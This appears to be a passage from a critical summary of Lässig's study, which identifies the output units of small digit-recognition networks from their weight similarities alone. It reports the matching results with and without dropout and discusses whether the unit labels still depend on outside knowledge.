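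He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled the ten output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the similarities between the units' incoming weights. The unit for 4 might resemble the unit for 9 more than the unit for 0, for example, and a pattern of such resemblances could identify all ten. He averaged the similarities over five networks with known labels, then tried all 3,628,800 ways of matching a new network's units to this reference and kept the closest match.

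The method matched every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, and 38% of units in networks trained without it (chance is 10%). Both kinds recognised digits about equally well, so networks with similar accuracy can differ in this property. With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because each unit is equally similar to the other. A trained decoder could also estimate how far each input unit's pixel lay from the centre of the image, with an R² of 0.844 for networks trained without dropout and 0.695 for those trained with it.

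Lässig considers the objection that his matching procedure is itself an outside decoder. He replies that it finds a structure that recurs across networks, even ones with different designs, whereas an image format imposes one. That is a fair reply about the structure, but the labels still come from outside. The procedure shows that a unit has the same place among its neighbours as the unit for 4 has in other networks, but someone had to know that those units stood for 4. Lässig acknowledges that his measure assumes a known context, including the type of network and the data, although he could tell from the connections alone which of two data sets a network had learned (99.8% of the time with dropout).

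The experimenter also chooses the reference networks, the layer and the measure of similarity. The method can only identify what networks have in common, because a concept found in only one network would have no match in the reference.
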